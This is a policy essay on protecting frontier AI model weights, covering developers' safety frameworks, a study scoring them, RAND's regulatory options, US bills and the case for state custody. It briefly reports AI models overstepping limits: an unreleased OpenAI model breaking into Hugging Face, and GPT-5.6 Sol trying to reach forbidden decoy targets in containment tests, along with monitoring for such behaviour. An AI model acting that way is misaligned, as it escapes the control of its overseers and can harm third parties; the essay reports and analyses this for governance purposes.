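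### How a test result becomes a security requirement

A safety framework starts with a scenario in which a model contributes to a catastrophe, such as a novice with a basic science degree using it to make a biological weapon. The developer works out what capability the model would need for this to happen, sets that as the capability threshold, and tests its models for it. If a model has crossed the threshold, or if the testers cannot rule it out, the framework requires stronger safeguards, usually including better security for the weights. Senior staff decide whether those safeguards are good enough, and under the stricter frameworks the developer must hold the model back until they are.

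Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In internal tests, the model was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Kaplan told TIME that the company was not sure the model was dangerous but could not rule it out, and had decided to "bias towards caution". Anthropic therefore released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft that it had not applied to any earlier model.

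In October 2024, the company had described its plans for the security half of the package on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have standing access to the weights. An engineer who needed them would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive only temporary access. The company would also plant fake model weights as bait for intruders, buy staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers, and sweep its offices for surveillance devices. It called these descriptions non-binding, but they show how much practical work a few worrying answers about pathogens can lead to.

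Somebody at the company makes a judgement at each step. The testers decide what counts as ruling out a danger, and their managers decide what counts as adequate protection. Kaplan said Anthropic could return Opus 4 to the weaker level if further tests were reassuring.

### How the five developers' frameworks differ

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped originate such policies, compared the twelve published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and eleven included measures to secure model weights. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), Meta and xAI had both.

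Anthropic and OpenAI describe their procedures in the most detail. OpenAI does so in its *Preparedness Framework* and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; capacity for catastrophic sabotage; automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement |
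| Security that follows | ASL-3 or better; about SL4 on RAND's scale as a recommendation to the whole industry for novel weapons and automated research | "Appropriate security controls" at High; at Critical, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk even during development |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees |
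| Who checks from outside | A yearly reviewer of procedure; reviewers of risk reports in some cases | Outside experts, whom the company consults |
| How it can change | Chief executive and officer propose, board approves | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, although METR lists cyber operations among the dangers that an earlier version covered. However good a model became at hacking, that ability alone would not trigger stronger security under Anthropic's policy, but it could place the model at the highest level under OpenAI's.

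The outside checks are also narrower than they sound. Anthropic's yearly reviewer assesses whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the result was safe. Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a risk report only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's board, asks for one, or if the company has both concluded that a model can largely automate AI research and removed important material from the report's public version. Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. By November 2026 it had given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

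OpenAI attaches conditions to the clause about rivals. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that the overall danger did not rise meaningfully. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

The other three developers use different kinds of threshold. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. They cover weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks it has described in advance, and says it will stop development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot reduce it. xAI describes quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. METR found that all twelve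 frameworks include a provision for updating the policy.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August and September 2026 is the best recent example of a developer applying its framework, and it supports the argument about speed. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

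OpenAI had already begun to tighten security during Astra's development. The measures included isolated test environments, limits on network access, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused all work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI went from a test result to this pause in one night, and a regulator would be unlikely to act that quickly.

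The pause caused OpenAI significant delays. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. On 18 August much of the work on Astra had yet to move to the more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff would be unable to proceed until the move was complete, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The company's new monitoring, designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour by a model, added about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

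On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It released Astra two days later, four weeks after the first warning, but limited the most powerful hacking functions to a small group of testers.

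The episode is less reassuring about whether developers know their own systems best. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but by the time the company suspected that Astra was one, some of the work on it had fallen short of the new standard. Astra, which turned out to be Critical, therefore probably had weaker protection for a time than OpenAI later thought it needed. Part of the urgency also came from an incident in July, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Business Today reported that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

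Outsiders also cannot tell how well OpenAI now protects the weights. A list of security measures does not show whether the whole system would stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Encryption, for example, defeats a thief who copies files from a disk, but not one who also obtains the keys. The published test results mostly concern the model's behaviour rather than theft of its weights. In one test of containment, with encouraging results, OpenAI checked whether Astra would break into forbidden systems when a task became difficult. It did not, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach decoy targets in 56 per cent of comparable tasks, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*.

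OpenAI is rewriting the framework. It told reporters in August that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. That is a fair reason to revise the framework, but it means the company is changing its rules just as they begin to constrain it.

### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what other companies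 did.

In the same version, however, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first had to meet the standard.

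The weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one by tricking the public version than by stealing the weights. It therefore reasoned that the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. This is reasonable if amateur weapon-makers are the only concern, but an insider could also sell the weights to a foreign government, which would want them for other purposes. The name ASL-3 can also mislead, because RAND's similarly named SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders.

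Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the main promise by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it also promises experimental "moonshot" security projects and comprehensive logging of its AI development, with AI systems searching the logs for threats. It includes security at about SL4, the level meant to stop most state operations, only in its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

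Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which seems at least as likely as the other two situations. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

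Its explanation is that one company cannot solve a collective problem. This has some merit for theft. If two developers have equally capable models and one guards its weights badly, a thief will target that one, and the other's expensive defences will prevent very little. But the same reasoning weakens the case for letting each developer set its own level of security, since the right level for one depends on what the others do.

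The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He argued that "the central principle is trust" because the company can revise the policy at any time. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and addresses the requirements of California's law in separate compliance documents, so the state's attorney general may not be able to enforce the company's best-known promises.

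### A study that scored the frameworks

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, measured how much the twelve frameworks commit their companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments earned higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them for consistency.

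The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Security is part of one group, "risk treatment", which also includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model will behave safely, so the figures below are not scores for security alone. The last column comes from METR's comparison in the same month.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Conditions for halting development? |
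|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 41% | 49% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% | No |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% | Eight of twelve |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which its authors call aspirational, so comparing developers with one another is more informative. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent on risk treatment, compared with 41 for Anthropic and 5 for xAI. Developers could therefore promise considerably more by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

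The study also found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Of these five developers, only Anthropic documented in detail a senior officer responsible for risk. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published in August, no longer had them.

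Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than the defences themselves. A company with excellent security might describe it briefly, and another might describe controls it does not have. Stelling and colleagues reply that a framework exists to let outsiders hold a company to account, so whatever it leaves out cannot serve that purpose. That seems right, but it means the scores are much better evidence about accountability than about how hard the weights would be to steal. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

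### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Perhaps the best evidence in the developers' favour came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

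Mathur reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and began replacing outside software with its own. Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company whose closest competitors are only months behind, and version 3.4 of its policy did not clearly require it.

Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. Many of the issues may have been minor, and finding them is a sign of diligence. But Anthropic had the highest score in the SaferAI study, and these issues were in its systems 18 months after it had announced its stronger security standard.

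## The case for security standards set by government

If a thief used a stolen frontier model to build a weapon or disable a hospital network, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer that lost it. They would have had no say in how many engineers could copy the weights or how much the company spent on guarding them. The developer can lose no more than its business is worth, but the harm to everyone else has no such limit. People who favour government standards conclude that the public should decide how strong an attacker a developer must withstand, though the developer's engineers could still decide how to do it.

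The United States government already sets security standards for nuclear power. A reactor's owner has strong commercial reasons to prevent sabotage, but still cannot operate it without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets security requirements and can suspend or revoke the licence. How far the comparison with AI holds depends on how dangerous a stolen model would be. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), points out that there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing great harm to society. Someone who expects a stolen model to help kill thousands of people will want rules like those for reactors, but someone who thinks the theft would mainly cost the developer money will not.

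A common standard would also help careful developers. A company that spends heavily on security risks falling behind rivals that don't, and Anthropic gives this as part of its reason for not committing to SL4 unilaterally. If every developer had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind the others by meeting it.

### Lessons from reactors, power grids and chemical plants

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, and studied how other American industries enforce security rules. They mention seven sets of rules in the text but list eight in their overview table. The extra one is probably FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, which a later table omits.

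The researchers concluded that a compliance regime needs clear requirements, independent checks, penalties, and an overseer with legal authority and enough skilled staff. Fewer companies complied where one of these was weak. The study is less informative about whether compliance stops intruders. There was too little public data to show which regimes produce the best security, and few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

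The nuclear regime is the strictest. Operators must report events that could compromise security, and the commission focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious ones. The commission also sets a "design basis threat", which describes the armed groups, insiders and hackers that a plant must be able to defeat, and mock attackers regularly test the guards. No American AI law specifies the attacker in this way. But another commission rule exempts operators from protecting a plant against attack by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The state is responsible for defending against those attacks. A law that required AI developers to keep out foreign intelligence services would therefore be stricter, in this respect, than nuclear law.

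The US electricity industry drafts its own reliability standards, and a federal commission approves and enforces them. The standards were voluntary at first. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, utilities set up a body now called NERC to write them. Some utilities ignored the rules, and NERC asked for the power to punish those that did. Congress provided it in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. A similar arrangement for AI would make good use of what developers' engineers know, but standards drafted by industry can have gaps. In 2019 government auditors found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommended.

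Chemical plants had the most flexible rules, under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The programme covered only sites that held more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. The government defined 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each site proposed its own way of achieving them for inspectors to review. A university could lock one laboratory building instead of fencing the whole campus. AI developers also differ in their buildings, suppliers and software, so similar rules might suit them. The programme's weakness was that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade.

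The programme then lost its legal basis. Congress had given it an expiry date, and in July 2023 the House voted almost unanimously to extend the programme. In the Senate, Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full debate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, has been unable to enforce the rules since. An AI security law with an expiry date could lapse in the same way, without a court striking it down or Congress voting to end it.

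The most useful evidence for AI security may come from industries that tried self-assessment. The health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to judge how well they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread failures. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, which requires a second check after a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. Outside checks can also fail. Some scanning tools used to certify companies to handle card payments missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

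### RAND's four options

From these cases, Mitch and colleagues developed four ways to improve security at AI developers and rated each of them.

| Option | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
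| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Light |

Under the second option, federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that met security requirements. Under the third, a consortium of developers would write the standards, hire auditors and publicly expel members that failed. Under the fourth, the government would share intelligence about attackers, test developers' defences and help vet their staff, without imposing any requirements.

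The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the "high" rating is for a regime that does not yet exist and whose standards are unfinished. The ranking is still plausible, because a voluntary scheme that demanded protection against foreign intelligence services would probably lose many members, who could avoid the expense by leaving. Mitch and colleagues think the choice between the options should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and how well the market already protects it.

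### A developer under the strictest option

RAND's most demanding option would need a new law. Congress would turn CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into a regulator with its own inspectors, under a five-member board that the Senate confirms.

A hypothetical developer, Northlight, has annual revenue of $20 billion and has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 computing operations. It registers the model through a secure government portal and reports how much computing power it used and where. The model falls in the highest of three risk tiers, which covers any model above 10^26 operations. Developers in the middle tier would have yearly audits, and those in the lowest would certify themselves.

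Northlight next looks for weaknesses in its computer systems, buildings, staffing and supply chain, and writes a security plan. The regulator requires some measures, which roughly match SL3 on RAND's scale. For others, it specifies only the result, such as preventing skilled state hackers from stealing or altering the weights, and Northlight chooses the method. The regulator reviews the plan and decides whether it is good enough.

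Inspectors then visit to compare the plan with what the company does. Suppose the plan lets only 40 people access the weights, but the inspectors find 300 working accounts. Government hackers from the NSA or CISA also attack the network and reach the weights through a contractor's login. The regulator orders Northlight to fix the critical failures within 30 days and checks its progress every month. Northlight pays no penalty if it fixes the failures in time.

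If it fails, the penalties increase. In RAND's example, fines for critical violations start at $10 million and rise by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. Northlight would reach its cap of $400 million after 78 days. The regulator could also publicise the failure and stop the company from training or offering frontier models until it had fixed the problem. Northlight would probably fear this suspension more than the fine, because its rivals are a few months behind.

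Even this option aims for only SL3 to SL4, so it would not require a developer to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Its tiers are also crude because they are based on computing power, which is an imperfect guide to danger. The middle tier starts at 10^23 operations, fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so it would include many small companies with harmless models. A small model distilled from a dangerous one could also be placed in a lower tier than its abilities justify.

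### Which American proposals would set a required level?

In the summer of 2026, after the three leading developers had all published ideas for federal legislation, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Some later proposals come closer to requiring this, but none yet specifies how well a developer must protect its model weights.

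The most detailed proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have required developers to publish their security procedures and undergo independent audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). CAISI would have received $100 million a year and written security standards, but only voluntary ones, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put the rules for frontier developers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July.

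The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, would make large developers publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights. Unlike those laws, it would also require a new under secretary of commerce to set "minimum requirements" within 180 days for every topic the framework must cover. The under secretary could arguably use this power to make all large developers secure their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, for example. A less ambitious official could interpret "minimum requirements" as a list of headings for developers to fill in.

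The bill would also close a gap in the state laws by making any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two outside checks. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their protections were good enough, and the verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

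Security counts as "good enough" if the verifier finds that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could defend mediocre security by arguing that the model might cure diseases. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so a theft that only helped China catch up might not affect the verifier's judgement.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, comes closest to setting a required level of security. It draws on the Energy Department's classification of nuclear hazards, which sets safeguards for each category. Government scientists, intelligence agencies and others would publish a similar scale for AI within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, as they do in large banks, and test whether each model's safeguards matched its danger and protected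 it from theft. But the document is a plan rather than a bill, and the penalties it describes mainly concern AI for high-risk military and intelligence work.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that also calls for federal standards. According to MeriTalk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards, and independent auditors would verify that a developer met them before it released a model. The framework lists dangers including cyberattacks and agents that escape from testing, but not stolen weights. NIST could presumably cover theft in its standards, but an audit just before release would come late because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends.

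Other proposals focus on testing. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to join a government evaluation programme and hand over their weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That could give the government another copy to guard. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). However, a developer cannot shut down a stolen copy running on someone else's chips.

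The developers' own proposals are less specific about security than about testing and transparency. In October, OpenAI followed its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls on governments to make developers "secure the systems they control". This would require developers to protect weights but would not specify how well. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that would require safety plans, incident reports and regular outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes these duties but mentions no required level of protection for weights.

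| Proposal | Who would decide how well developers protect their weights? | Would it set a required level? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developer, in Biometric Update's account | No sign of one |
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary of commerce, through minimum requirements | Possibly, by regulation |
| Cantwell framework | NIST, if its standards cover theft | Possibly |
| Unsigned framework of November 2026 | NIST and other federal agencies | Yes, but nobody has written it yet |
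| OpenAI's October proposals | Not specified | No, only a general duty |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer, in Baker Botts' account | No sign of one |

In September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care could cover careless storage of model weights, but judges would probably have to decide what counted as careless, perhaps only after a theft.

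### Stopping training until the weights are secure

In the strictest version of the argument, companies would have to prevent the theft of their model weights before training more powerful models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested after the November elections that Congress could require this. He considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, though this is a suspicion and not a documented theft. Such theft would give the Chinese government fuller access to some American models than the US government has.

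Two proposals come close to this. Senator Bernie Sanders wants companies to suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety requirements, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports. His bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses humans at most tasks. In his outline of 30 November, Amodei proposed safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If one of those thresholds covered security, it would have much the same effect as Wiblin's rule.

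Such a rule would delay a developer's next model if the developer neglected security, whereas at present the security work itself causes delay. The executives who most wanted to move fast would therefore have the strongest reason to pay for better protection. The rule would also limit what a thief could take, since the company would create no new weights until it could guard them.

Choosing which level of security to require is difficult. Developers might take months to meet a requirement of SL3. Requiring SL5, which RAND considered infeasible in 2024 for a model connected to the internet, could stop training for years. A halt that long could erase the American lead that the requirement was meant to protect, and it would not protect models that developers had already trained. A rule that required SL3 now and SL4 at a later date would avoid such a long halt, but it would leave the weights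 exposed to state attackers in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act includes a more limited power to stop work. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development for up to 90 days at a time after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the definition of that risk includes how a developer stores the model, extremely poor security might justify a suspension, but ordinary weaknesses would not.

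### What the new Congress might pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them, since several Republican senators already want one. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it takes 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives.

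A veto is a serious possibility. Trump dismissed the developers' calls for a slowdown in September and has opposed binding rules. But his executive order endorses protecting intellectual property from theft by adversaries, so he would find it more awkward to reject a bill that only protects model weights from China than a general safety law. Congress could also attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Lawmakers were already trying this with stricter controls on chip exports.

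Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), members of both parties support compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. A law on published frameworks and audits therefore looks more likely than one that sets a required level of security.

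### Objections to a mandate

Critics object first to the cost. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could slow even rich developers and help foreign competitors that face no such rules. Federal agencies normally have to estimate the costs and benefits of a new regulation, as the government did for chemical plants. They could estimate the cost of locks, inspectors and lost working time reasonably well. The benefit would be much harder to estimate because nobody knows how likely a theft is or how much damage it would do, so an agency's figures would depend heavily on its assumptions.

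The worry about competitiveness would be weaker if other countries also imposed standards. Australia's government said in November that it would require companies offering frontier models there to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is helping to develop technical standards but "is not seeking to mandate requirements", as it explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

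A mandate could also keep small companies out of the market. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees find the security rules for defence contractors a serious barrier, and some have given up defence work. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by applying its main duties only to developers that, over three years, have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. But because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on an extremely capable model and sold nothing would not need a security framework, although its weights could be as dangerous as any other developer's. A threshold based on spending alone or tested capabilities alone would cover it.

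Government standards can also encourage box-ticking. A company that has to install 200 listed controls may install them all and stop thinking about how an intruder would get in. The list can go out of date too. FAI, an American think tank, argues that writing today's technical standards into a statute would be a mistake for this reason, and praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving the details to outside experts. Specifying outcomes helps, because a developer then has to show that its defences work, but it also leaves more to inspectors' judgment, and two inspectors may disagree about whether a defence is adequate. Penetration tests are the best safeguard against box-ticking, because they show whether government hackers can reach a company's weights.

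Someone has to run those tests, and regulators have often lacked staff. Between 2010 and 2023 the health department lost 30 per cent of the investigators who enforce its data rules, and at one point it had 60 of them for more than a million organisations. So few companies train frontier AI models that each could have its own team of inspectors. But those inspectors would need to understand both AI systems and foreign intelligence services, and most people who do could probably earn far more at a developer. The FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers instead, but that market barely exists. Brundage (2026) and co-authors from more than two dozen institutions wrote in January that outsiders lacked reliable ways to judge whether developers' claims about safety and security were true.

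Published standards could help attackers if they were too specific. A rule that every developer must have the same alarm system, for example, would tell a thief what to expect. A regulator can avoid this by publishing the goal and keeping the details secret, as the nuclear commission does with its design basis threat, which it describes publicly only in general terms. The larger danger is the regulator's own files, which would contain the security plans of every leading developer. In January 2024 hackers broke into the online system where chemical plants had filed their vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the plants that someone might have accessed their files. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive plans at the developers' offices and keeping no copies.

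The hardest objection to answer is that the companies may end up controlling the rules. They have the experts, they are already drafting bills, and a large developer might welcome requirements that a smaller rival could not afford. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would also choose and pay their own verifiers, who might hesitate to fail a client when only a handful of others could replace it. The bill requires verifiers to prove their independence from the industry, and has Congress's auditors report on it every year. These precautions are useful, but much would still depend on the under secretary, who is appointed by the commerce secretary and could set the minimum requirements very low. The bill would also bar states from adding their own rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports, so California could not make up for a weak federal standard by making its own law stricter.

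## The case for the state guarding the most dangerous models itself

Supporters of state custody want the government to guard the most dangerous AI models itself. They argue that no company can keep out a foreign intelligence service, however large the legal fine for failing. They want AI to follow the example of nuclear power, where the state, rather than the plant's owner, defends against foreign governments.

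Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "probably impossible" for a private company to protect its model weights once stealing them became the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. He also predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AI much smarter than people. He presented this mainly as a forecast, expecting officials to stop leaving AI to start-ups once they realised it could decide wars.

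*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, since such state operations rarely become public. The report also cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, for AI that matches human abilities.

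### Powers that only a state has

A company usually learns of an attack once the attackers reach its network. An intelligence agency may hear of it earlier, by intercepting the attackers' messages or recruiting one of their colleagues. A government can also deter attacks by arresting spies or retaliating against the country that sent them.

The state also has more power over staff than a company does. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an American company may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to. Government vetting can cover an employee's finances, sexual preferences, drug use and relatives abroad, and cleared staff may need permission to travel to a conference. At many government sites they have to leave their phones outside and work in a secure, windowless room called a SCIF. Aschenbrenner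 would add constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and government protection for the data centres.

But a government can use most of these powers on a company's behalf. It can warn the company about an operation, clear its staff and post soldiers at its gates without owning its models. Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone would justify a government-led project. Security seems to me a stronger argument for close government involvement than for taking control away from the companies. His other arguments support that step better. He thinks no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in existence, and that competing companies would struggle to slow down together when safety required it.

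### Four degrees of state involvement

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who pays | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-sharing and staff vetting | Developer | Developer, with the state paying for its own agencies' help | Developer |
| Government-run secure sites for private models | Developer, on premises the state guards | Probably both | Developer, though the state controls the site |
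| Public-private partnership | Joint project, under state protection | Governments, companies and investors | Mainly the US government |
| Full public ownership | Government | Taxpayers | Government |

Intelligence-sharing and vetting would change the least, but Belfield expects strict vetting and working conditions to hurt recruitment badly and slow research. He therefore doubts that any company would adopt them unless the government helped and made the company's competitors do the same, so this arrangement probably needs a mandate too.

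Under the next arrangement, a developer might train its model at a site where a government agency runs the network and soldiers guard the building. The developer would still own the weights but would not fully control them, because the guards could refuse to let them leave the site. To sell the model to the public, the developer would have to copy the weights to ordinary data centres connected to the internet, where the site's defences would not protect them. Such a site would therefore suit models that are still in training or too dangerous to release.

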